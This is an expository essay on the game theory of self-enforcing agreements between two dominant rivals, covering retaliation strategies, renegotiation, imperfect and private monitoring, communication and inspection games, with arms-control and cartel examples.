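# Enforcing cooperation between two dominant agents when no neutral verifier exists

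## Making an agreement with no referee

Self-enforcing cooperation lasts without an outside authority to uphold it. Most everyday deals have such an authority, since a court can act against a tenant who stops paying rent or a supplier who fails to deliver. States have no comparable authority above them. Because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher power, they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, as Oye argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). They still make arms treaties and tariff truces, and some of these last.

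An agreement is hardest to enforce when only two parties matter and each is stronger than anyone who could police it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position during the Cold War, and the United States and China would be if they agreed to limit artificial intelligence. Both sides may gain from such a deal, but each also has a reason to break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when the deal can hold.

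### Observing, judging and punishing

A neutral verifier is an outsider both parties trust to observe compliance and report on it truthfully. A full referee also judges whether the observed conduct broke the rules and punishes the side that broke them. Any of these three roles may be missing from a deal.

During détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, there was no judge to decide whether either side had broken an agreement. The two governments had signed a Basic Principles Agreement, but according to Oye they defined defection from it in markedly different ways. Better observation would not have settled the matter, since two governments can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a breach occurred. Careful drafting can settle some of these disputes in advance. CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries restricted militarily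 useful exports to the Soviet Union, kept a long agreed list of prohibited goods. Selling something outside the list was not a breach, so it gave the other members no cause to retaliate.

The United States, China and 186 other countries have ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons. In 2025, fifty years after it took effect, the treaty still had no mechanism to verify compliance, according to an anniversary report that Portside republished. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that proposals to create one were under consideration in 2023.

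The convention also has no body that can punish its strongest members against their will. According to the United Nations brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), Article VI lets members ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach and requires them to comply with the Council's decisions. But the United States, Russia and China can each veto sanctions. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the procedure to complain about US-funded laboratory work there. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, treats the charge as part of a long disinformation campaign. Even if the charge had been true, the United States could have vetoed any Council sanctions against it.

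### Telser's definition

An old legal and philosophical tradition holds that trade is impossible unless a third party punishes theft and broken promises. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, wrote that the standard economic model of exchange rests on this tradition. Lester Telser had already analyzed agreements without a third-party enforcer in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980).

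Telser defined a self-enforcing agreement as one that remains in force only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing the agreement than ending it. The parties themselves decide whether a violation has occurred, and a party that discovers one has no recourse except to end the agreement. No outsider establishes the facts, estimates the damage or decides whether the breach was deliberate or accidental. Each party quits only when what it would gain now by quitting exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. The article's reprint, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987), opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should break faith when keeping it would be against his interest. Telser assumed that both parties would follow this advice and looked for the conditions under which they would still keep the agreement.

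Under this definition, whether an agreement lasts depends on what each party believes, so it can survive a real breach that nobody discovers and collapse over an imagined one. A court can fit damages to the harm, but the penalty of ending the deal is as severe after a trivial breach as after a grave one. A party with no other penalty must either overlook small violations or give up something valuable because of them.

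With an enforceable contract, by contrast, an outsider can compel performance, but only on matters the outsider can see, which economists call "verifiable". Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, gives the example of a worker who can put effort into one of three projects. The manager sees which project the worker picks, but a court sees only a signal that is either high or low.

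| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Joint gain | Chance of a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Project 1 is best for the pair. Suppose the contract pays the worker a bonus whenever the signal is high. The worker prefers project 2 to project 1 if the bonus is below 40, and prefers project 3 to project 1 if it is above 22. Every bonus falls into at least one of those ranges, so no bonus the court enforces can get the worker to choose project 1. To reach the full gain of 8, the worker and manager need an understanding that they enforce themselves. Self-enforcement therefore plays a role even where courts work well. Watson adds that all enforcement is at some level self-enforcement, because judges and police officers also respond to incentives; economists treat them as outside the game for convenience.

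Coercion differs from a self-enforcing agreement, which leaves each party better off than it would be without the agreement. A party that gives in to a threat would usually prefer to have had no dealings with the other side. Repeated dealings can produce either outcome. Oye points out that in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, a driver may refuse to swerve today to frighten the other into swerving next time.

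A pure coordination problem needs no enforcement. Once everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by moving to the right. Past compliance with a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an analyst who sees cooperation should first ask whether either side had anything to gain by defecting, and one who sees conflict should first ask whether the two sides had any common interest.

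### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a deal that both sides want and both would break. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which pursued game theory for its possible uses in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of two players either cooperates by keeping the deal or defects by breaking it. The payoffs below come from New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, with A's payoff first in each pair.

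| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, while the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Each player gets the reward, R = 3, if both cooperate and the punishment, P = 1, if both defect.

Suppose the game lasts one round and A expects B to cooperate. A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so A defects. If A expects B to defect, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A still defects. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3. Neither player has to be malicious or guess anything about the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each needs to know only its own payoffs. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change the outcome, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

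With the same payoffs, if a referee saw every defection and fined the defector more than 2, cheating on a cooperator would yield less than 3, and cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other side did. If the referee caught only half of all defections, the fine would have to exceed 4, because a player multiplies the fine by the chance of being caught. Heavier fines can therefore make up for poor observation, but only up to the largest fine the referee can impose, which is close to zero when the players are two dominant agents.

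### The stag hunt

Cooperation can fail because the parties lack confidence in each other, even when neither is tempted to cheat. The usual model is the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms assigns payoffs to it in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two who hunt the stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who is sure the other will stay has no reason to leave for the hare. One who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or leave expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so chooses the hare. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to stay.

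Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses a rowing boat to distinguish three games. In the first, two men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Each would row even if the other rested, so cooperation is easy. In the second, they sit side by side with one oar each, and a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. Each will row if he is confident that the other will, which makes it a stag hunt. In the third, each man has a pair of oars again but no dinner is waiting, and the effort of rowing outweighs the pleasure of arriving sooner. Each would rather leave the work to the other, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

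How much information helps two rivals cooperate depends on the game they are playing. In a stag hunt, convincing proof that the other side is cooperating solves the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player with the same proof can defect and get a payoff of 5 instead of 3, so verification helps only if the defection it reveals is punished.

A dilemma can also turn into a stag hunt if the payoffs change. With the numbers above, this would happen if the reward rose above 5 or the temptation fell to 2. Skyrms shows that repeating the game can have the same effect, although the players still need some trust to settle on cooperation.

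### Why two dominant agents are a special case

Much of the theory of cooperation without courts relies on other people to punish a cheater. Thomas Hobbes told a "Foole" who sees no reason to keep covenants that no society would knowingly take in a man who breaks them. Kandori (1992) formalized a version of this argument in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* for people who change partners over time. Cheating one partner brings sanctions from others, and a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion is especially powerful in small groups whose members can watch one another, and they list the medieval Maghribi traders and their overseas agents among the well-known examples.

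Two dominant agents have no such community. Other states or firms may complain about a violation and impose some costs, but by assumption they are too weak to make the violator regret it. Shunning also fails, because it depends on having a choice of partners. Skyrms describes a model in which individuals have that choice and learn whom to deal with, so stag hunters find each other and cooperation can spread by imitation. But a dominant agent that walks away from a cheating rival still has to live with that rival, without a deal.

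Oye makes a good case that small numbers do help cooperation. Two parties can identify a common interest and negotiate over it more easily than many can. He contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to reach an understanding, with 1914, when a larger set of powers would have had to do so. With two parties, retaliation also affects only the one that defected, and the injured party can't leave the punishing to someone else. In a larger group, retaliation can hurt bystanders. If one of twenty prisoners confesses and the others respond by confessing in the next round, they punish the innocent along with the guilty, and cooperation may collapse altogether.

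Having only two players makes retaliation simpler, but if the injured side misses a violation or cannot answer it, no one else will step in. Oye adds that governments are not single actors. Arms manufacturers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint, so a state may see clearly what the other side has done and still fail to respond in kind.

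The strength of a threat to retaliate depends heavily on time. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. A leader in a final term probably has a lower δ than one seeking re-election. The detection lag L is the number of rounds in which a violator benefits before the other side finds out and responds. Breakout is a violation that gives the violator a lasting advantage before the other side can respond, as a surprise attack might when offence is stronger than defence.

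## Retaliation as the only penalty

In Telser's account, a party that discovers a breach can only end the agreement. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, ending it does not hurt the violator, because there is no later cooperation to lose. The threat matters when both sides expect to face the same choice again and neither knows which round will be the last. Each side must then weigh what it would gain by cheating now against what it would lose afterwards.

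### How patient the two sides must be

The harshest response is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

Suppose both sides follow this plan. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A side that keeps the deal earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). A side that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

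3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A larger temptation payoff T raises the threshold, and a worse payoff P without the deal lowers it.

Impatience reduces δ, and so does the risk that the deal will lapse for some unrelated reason. If a government values a guaranteed payoff next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now, but sees a one-in-five chance that the deal will lapse first, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

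The calculation so far assumes that the violator gains for only one round before retaliation starts. With a detection lag of L rounds, it earns 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2. A payoff that arrives when retaliation starts must therefore be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. With a lag of three rounds, δ must be at least about 0.79. A shorter lag lowers the required δ, so faster detection can make up for impatience.

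Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derived the same condition for a continuous-time game and used it to compare deals with different terms. Suppose a deal gives A 4 per round and B 2, instead of 3 each. A then needs a δ of only 1/4, but B needs (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, and the deal lasts only if both are willing to keep it. Lopsided deals between equally strong sides are therefore harder to enforce. A side that suffers more without a deal will accept worse terms. If mutual defection gave B 0.5 instead of 1, B's threshold would fall to 2/3.

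All these thresholds assume that the victim eventually sees the violation clearly and can still retaliate by then. Noisy evidence undermines the first assumption, and breakout undermines the second.

### What the folk theorem leaves undecided

Retaliation can sustain many different deals. The folk theorem covers games that repeat without end and in which the players observe each other's actions. In these games, any pair of average payoffs that the players can jointly produce, and that gives each more than it can guarantee itself alone, can be achieved in some equilibrium if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. This holds even if every threat must be credible, meaning that no player, acting alone, would want to back out of carrying it out.

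In the running example, either side can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. The theorem therefore covers equal cooperation as well as an arrangement in which both cooperate in odd rounds and A exploits B in even ones, giving A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is.

The theorem shows that two patient rivals can cooperate without a referee, but not that they will or how they will divide the gains. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, get a specific prediction by allowing for a chance that each player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy. But their players can offer each other enforceable contracts, which two dominant agents cannot.

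### Forgiveness and penance

After a violation, permanent retaliation hurts the victim as much as the violator. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, endless mutual defection is worth 10 to each side and renewed cooperation is worth 30, so both would gain by overlooking the breach. A side that expects to be forgiven will therefore cheat, because cheating yields 32 (5 now plus 27 from later cooperation) and keeping the deal yields 30.

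Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that threatening to end cooperation permanently after one player cheats is inconsistent, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation will not give it up for good over a single violation. The usual test of credibility misses this problem because it checks only whether one player would abandon the punishment alone, while resuming cooperation requires both players to agree.

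A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if, whatever has happened so far, the players never reach a point where both would prefer to jump to another point in the same plan. Permanent retaliation fails this test because, after a violation, both sides would rather go back to the start of the plan. A plan is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, the players never have a reason to switch together to a different weakly renegotiation-proof plan.

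An early version of this work claimed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails the test. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that cooperation can pass if the punishing player always profits from the punishment. A penance has this property. If A cheats, then in the next round A cooperates while B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. Both then return to cooperation. If A defects during the penance, it starts again in the following round.

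B has no reason to forgive A early, because it earns 5 during the penance and would earn only 3 from immediate cooperation. A accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/3, because by refusing it would gain 1 now but lose 3 in the next round. Deterring A from cheating requires more patience. By cheating, A gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so δ must be at least 2/3, compared with only 1/2 under permanent retaliation.

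The threshold depends on the length of the penance. Two rounds lower it to about 0.58, but three raise it to 0.69, because a less patient violator would rather keep refusing than complete the penance. If the two sides toss a coin after each round to decide whether the penance ends, the threshold falls to 1/2. This agrees with Farrell and Maskin's general result in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) that, in the prisoner's dilemma, ruling out joint forgiveness does not raise the discount factor that cooperation requires.

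The penance needs to be longer when detection is slow. If A can cheat for three rounds before B responds, it gains 2 in each, and a single round of penance is too short to offset that gain at any δ. One remedy is to make the penance as long as the lag. For a lag of L rounds, this deters cheating if δ^L ≥ 2/3.

| Detection lag (rounds) | Lowest δ with permanent retaliation | Lowest δ with a penance as long as the lag |
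|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In an arms agreement, penance would mean that the violator stays within the limits for a set period while the other side exceeds them. A dominant state would have to accept this voluntarily, since nobody could force it to. The two sides would also have to agree on who cheated. If each thinks the other cheated, each exceeds the limits and waits for the other to do penance.

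The prisoner's dilemma is also an unusually favourable case, because one player can keep the other's payoff low while doing very well itself. Farrell and Maskin show that other games are less favourable. When two firms compete on price and the cheaper one takes the whole market, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper, neither player can keep the other's payoff low without also doing badly, and no cooperation survives. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The penance above does not depend on that proof, since its arithmetic can be checked directly.

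Some theorists think the stricter test overestimates how readily players would forgive, because it assumes they will accept any proposal that benefits both. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that a plan can deter such proposals by penalizing whoever offers to forgive. Farrell and Maskin describe a related idea of Asheim's, in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Forgiving is then risky for the victim, because the other side could cheat again and invoke the original plan to escape punishment. If either objection is right, permanent retaliation is more credible than Farrell and Maskin allow. It would still be dangerous for two governments that might misread each other, since one mistake would end cooperation permanently.

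### Why a long future can delay agreement

More patience has made a deal easier to keep in every calculation so far, but Fearon argued that it can also make a deal harder to reach. Two states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and they usually prefer different terms. The more each state values the future, the more its preferred terms are worth to it, and the longer it will hold out for them.

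His model has two possible deals for dividing a benefit of 1. Under the deal that the first state prefers, it gets x and the second state gets 1 − x. Under the other, the first state gets a smaller share, y, and the second gets 1 − y. Each state refuses the deal it likes less until one of them gives in, and while they wait they bear costs c₁ and c₂ per unit of time. If both deals are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

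(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where r is the discount rate, so a patient state has a low r. As r approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

In one of Fearon's examples, a state's better deal is worth 1 (x), its worse deal is worth 0 (y), and it loses 5 while it waits. Compared with having no deal, the better deal is therefore worth 20 percent more than the worse one. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. At 1 percent, the average wait is ten years, and they settle within a year less than 10 percent of the time. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium of the game, and the states settle sooner in others.

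Two dominant agents are especially prone to this kind of stalemate because neither has anyone else to settle with if the other holds out. In talks among many states, by contrast, a state that holds out risks being left behind when the others settle without it.

Fearon's main case is the arms race of the 1950s. Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. The memo fits Fearon's reading well, but it does not show that the Soviet Union could have offered any terms Dulles would have accepted.

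Other evidence is only suggestive. Territorial disputes, where a settlement would hold for a very long time, often last decades, as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has, while governments arrange joint interventions in currency markets quickly. But Fearon had no direct measure of how much leaders discount the future, and these cases differ in many other ways.

The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible. If the states could offer any compromise and each knew how much the other would lose by waiting, standard bargaining theory predicts that they would settle immediately, however patient they were. If each is unsure of the other's losses, long delays are again possible, because a state can show that waiting does it little harm only by holding out.

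Fearon also explains why actual negotiations are poor evidence of how serious a problem cheating is. Governments that expect every possible deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, so serious talks take place mostly where enforcement looks manageable. Studies of those talks find leaders arguing over terms and rarely worrying about violations, because the studies leave out cases where fear of cheating prevented a deal.

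### Bargaining power inside a continuing deal

In Fearon's model, states bargain once and then enforce the result, but real parties can reopen the terms at any time. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, let the players negotiate in every round and pay each other. They found that the best play under agreement generally requires the players to do worse when they disagree, much as strikes and lockouts destroy value while the parties argue. Farrell and Maskin expected players to renegotiate away from a bad outcome, whereas Miller and Watson ask what each side would have to pay to avoid it.

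In a simplified version with the running payoffs, suppose A has cheated and will do one round of penance if talks fail, which gives A 0 and B 5. Cooperating instead would give them a total of 6, 1 more than under penance. With equal bargaining power they split the extra 1 evenly, so A ends up with 0.5 and B with 5.5. To reach this split, they cooperate at once and A pays B 2.5. A now loses 2.5 for the violation instead of 3, so the δ needed to deter it rises from 2/3 to 0.8. If A had all the bargaining power, it would lose only 2, and no δ below 1 would deter cheating.

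*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, the earlier draft by Miller and Watson, gives a general condition for the prisoner's dilemma when the players have equal bargaining power. Patient players can sustain cooperation only if a player who exploits a cooperator gains more than the cooperator loses, both measured relative to mutual defection. The payoffs in the running example meet this condition, since the exploiter gains 4 and the cooperator loses 1.

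Bargaining power can also determine whether cooperation is possible. In the same draft, an employer depends on a worker whose effort no court can enforce. If the employer has all the bargaining power, the worker never gets a share of the gains and so has nothing to lose by slacking. In Miller and Watson (2023), *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, the worker's effort rises with the worker's bargaining power, and even very patient parties may fall short of the best joint result. But in a modified prisoner's dilemma from the draft, players who are patient enough can cooperate efficiently unless their power is exactly equal.

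These results assume that the players can pay each other money. Rival governments seldom settle treaty violations in cash. A violator would more likely have to offer concessions in trade or on other weapons, and the two sides could also dispute the value of those concessions.

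## Evidence that only one side sees

The thresholds for retaliation rest on the assumption that the injured side eventually sees a violation clearly. Real tests miss some violations and wrongly flag some partners who kept the deal.

Suppose a government has similar deals with 1,000 partners and 5 percent of them cheat. Its test catches 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest partners. It therefore flags 40 cheats and 95 honest partners, so only about 30 percent of the flagged partners are cheats. A pass is much more reliable, since only about 1 percent of the partners who pass are cheats.

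A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. About 77 percent of partners who fail both tests would then be cheats. But the second test also delays detection, and it adds nothing if the same harmless building sets off the alarm both times.

A dominant agent has only one rival that matters, so the 5 percent becomes its own estimate of the chance that this rival is cheating. An official who starts from 50 percent will put the chance at 89 percent after the same alarm. Two officials can therefore agree on the test's accuracy and result but disagree about whether to retaliate.

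### Punishment when nobody cheated

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much, or only that demand has fallen. In the model, a price below an agreed trigger starts a price war of fixed length, after which the members restrict output again.

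If the plan works, nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members know this during the war, but they still have to fight it, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

In the running example, suppose both sides see the same alarm, which goes off with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.8 if one of them cheats. Each alarm starts a period of mutual defection as punishment. Cheating gains 2 now and raises the chance of punishment by 0.7, so to deter it, the punishment must lower a side's payoff by at least 2/0.7, or about 2.86, in present value. Honest sides still incur this loss after 10 percent of rounds, which reduces their average payoff by about 0.29, from 3 to at most 2.71.

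Under this plan, more patience does not recover the loss. With δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, and each side averages 2.71. Permanent retaliation also deters cheating, but the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, and each side averages only 2.05.

If the alarm also shows which side it concerns, the two can use penance instead. A round of penance gives the pair a total of 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection and 6 under cooperation, so a false alarm wastes much less. But after a false alarm, a dominant state would have to do penance for a violation it knows it did not commit.

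Patience can only partly make up for poor evidence. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a bound on how strong the players' incentives can be, given their discounting, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium. The bound applies whether the evidence is public or private. A folk theorem that lets the discount factor δ approach 1 while the quality of evidence stays fixed can therefore overstate how much cooperation is possible in a real deal, where both patience and evidence are limited.

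### When neither side knows what the other has seen

All members of Green and Porter's cartel see the same price, but rival governments rely largely on their own intelligence. Under private monitoring, each party sees only its own evidence about the other's conduct.

Evidence that only one side sees weakens the threat to punish. After a public alarm, A defects because it knows that B has seen the alarm too and is about to defect. Now suppose that only A sees the alarm and can't infer from it what B has seen. If the deal gives B good reason to comply, A should conclude that the alarm is false and still expect B to cooperate in the next round. If cooperating was strictly better for A before the alarm, it still is, so A ignores the alarm. B can work this out in advance and cheat.

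One solution is to choose punishments that leave each side exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the other has seen. Game theorists call such a plan a belief-free equilibrium. With δ = 0.9 and private tests that have the same error rates as before, each side could follow these rules:

- Start by cooperating, and after an alarm switch to defecting with probability 2/9.
- While defecting, return to cooperation with probability 1/9 after each round without an alarm.

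If A cheats while B is cooperating, it gains 2 now but raises by 0.7 × 2/9 the chance that B will switch to defecting. A switch lowers A's present value by about 12.9, so the expected loss is also 2. If B is defecting, A loses 1 by cooperating, and the higher chance that B will return to cooperation is worth exactly 1. Because A does equally well either way, it doesn't need to guess what B has seen. Each side averages 2.71, as it did with the public alarm.

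Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, showed that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so they do not withstand small changes in how opponents behave. The example suggests why, since A is indifferent and has no reason to switch with probability 2/9 rather than some other probability. But if A switches less often, B does better by cheating. A government in A's position would have to run a precise lottery over whether to break off cooperation, even though it would gain nothing from getting the odds right.

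The most general positive result for two players is in Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022), which proves that the folk theorem holds in all but exceptional cases, provided that each player's evidence can take enough different values. The players don't need to communicate or share a random device. Sufficiently patient rivals could therefore come close to the full payoff of 3 each, although a yes-or-no alarm may take too few values for the theorem to apply.

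### What communication adds

Messages can replace the missing public signal. When B announces what it has seen, both sides know the announcement and can base their next moves on it. Sugaya (2012) used this in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* to prove a folk theorem with cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can check. The theorem requires, roughly, that each action a player might take has a distinct statistical effect on what someone else observes.

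Since nobody can check the messages, the players need a reason to tell the truth. In the running example, if B's report of an alarm leads to mutual defection, B loses 2 per round relative to cooperation and would rather hide the alarm. B would rather invent an alarm if the report leads to penance by A, because B then gains 2 per round. Alternating penance with mutual defection gives B 5 and 1 in turn, which averages 3, the same as cooperation, so a patient B has no reason to lie. A averages only 0.5, which still deters A from cheating.

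With three or more players, a third party may be able to contradict a false report, but with two, only B can report on A. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for three or more players, covering outcomes that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. For two players he proved the narrower result that they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome, where neither could do better without the other doing worse.

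Compte's method delays the reports. Suppose B reports only after every second round, and A faces punishment only if both rounds produced an alarm. The chance of this is 1 percent if A is honest and 8 percent if A cheats once, so A must lose about 29 when punished for the threat to deter cheating. An honest A's expected loss is then 0.29 for every two rounds, half of what it was with a report after every round. But the punishment is ten times heavier, and only a very patient side would lose that much by giving up future cooperation. A also must not find out during the delay whether the first round produced an alarm, because if it knew there had been none, it could cheat safely in the second.

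Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, reached similar conclusions about firms that may be cutting prices in secret. A firm cannot see its rival's discounts, but an unexplained fall in its own sales is imperfect evidence of them. They constructed equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report what they have observed, and proved folk theorems. These results support the common belief that communication makes collusion easier.

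Sugaya's later theorem shows that two very patient players can in principle cooperate without communicating. Communication still allows a simpler plan, because both players respond to the same announcement and neither has to infer what the other knows. All these theorems assume that the players know how often their evidence is wrong and what it is evidence of. Governments often lack that knowledge. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that there was a radar near Krasnoyarsk but argued over its purpose.

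### How often to inspect

An inspector can choose how much evidence to gather. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to inspect, and the other decides whether to violate without knowing the first player's choice. Suppose B gains 10 from an undetected violation, loses 30 from a detected one and gets 0 by complying. If A inspects with probability p and an inspection always reveals a violation, B expects 10(1 − p) − 30p from violating. This is zero when p is 25 percent, so B does better by complying at any higher rate.

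If inspections catch only half of violations, A has to inspect 50 percent of the time to keep the chance of detection at 25 percent. If they catch fewer than a quarter, even constant inspection is not enough. In general, to deter violations, the chance of detection must exceed the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a detected one (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

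A court could impose the loss of 30 as a fine. Without a court, only A can punish B, by withdrawing cooperation that B values. In the running example, B gains 2 from a violation and loses 2δ/(1 − δ) if A retaliates permanently from the next round. With δ = 0.8 that loss is 8, so a detected violation leaves B worse off by 6. This is three times the gain from an undetected violation, the same ratio as 30 to 10, so inspecting 25 percent of the time is again enough, though a weaker threat would require more frequent inspection.

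| A's response to a detected violation | δ | Future loss to B | Lowest inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 0.9 | 18 | 11% |
| Permanent retaliation | 0.8 | 8 | 25% |
| Permanent retaliation | 0.6 | 3 | 67% |
| One round of penance | 0.8 | 2.4 | 83% |

A's willingness to retaliate therefore matters as much as its ability to detect violations. If B expects A to forgive a violation, B has less to lose from being caught, and even frequent inspection may not deter it.

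### Why some cheating persists

Inspections take money and effort. If A were sure that B would comply, it would stop inspecting, and B would then violate. If A were sure that B would violate, it would always inspect, and B would then comply. The one-round game therefore has only one equilibrium, in which A chooses at random whether to inspect and B chooses at random whether to comply.

Suppose A loses 1 for each inspection, 10 for each violation it catches and 30 for each violation it misses. Catching a violation then reduces A's loss by 20. For A to be willing to inspect only some of the time, B must violate exactly 5 percent of the time, because 5 percent of 20 equals the 1 that A loses by inspecting. This rate depends only on A's payoffs. Doubling B's loss from being caught, from 30 to 60, would cut the inspection rate from 25 to about 14 percent, but B would still violate 5 percent of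 the time. Reducing A's loss per inspection to 0.2 would lower the violation rate to 1 percent.

Avenhaus found the same pattern in a model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. The fare affects how often the inspectors check but not how many people dodge it. In the model, fines also exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it. According to Avenhaus, the inspectors were checking at about the right rate, but not purely at random, and habitual fare dodgers often recognized them in time.

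False alarms can sustain cheating even when inspections are free, because an inspector that expects compliance has no reason to carry out inspections that could only produce false alarms. In Avenhaus's arms control model, suppose the test catches 80 percent of violations and produces false alarms 10 percent of the time when the other side complies. If a false alarm harms the inspector one-tenth as much as missing a violation instead of catching it, the other side violates about 1.2 percent of the time.

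Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists have often criticized such models for assuming that a state might violate a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain by violating the treaty.

### Announcing the policy first

The inspector can do better by committing in advance. In Maschler's (1966) *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, the inspector announces the probability with which it will inspect. The other side cannot openly threaten to break its word, because it has already promised to comply.

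With the numbers above, if A commits to inspecting 26 percent of the time, B does better by always complying, and A loses an average of 0.26 per round. Without the commitment, A expects to lose 1.5 per round, which is the loss from a missed violation (30) times the 5 percent chance that B violates. B's expected payoff is essentially zero in both cases, so A's gain does not come at B's expense.

A has to keep inspecting even though it expects to find nothing, and B has to believe that A will. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a "roulette wheel" that triggers an inspection with a probability both sides can verify. Repeated dealings can also support A's commitment to inspect, since A will face violations later if it grows lax.

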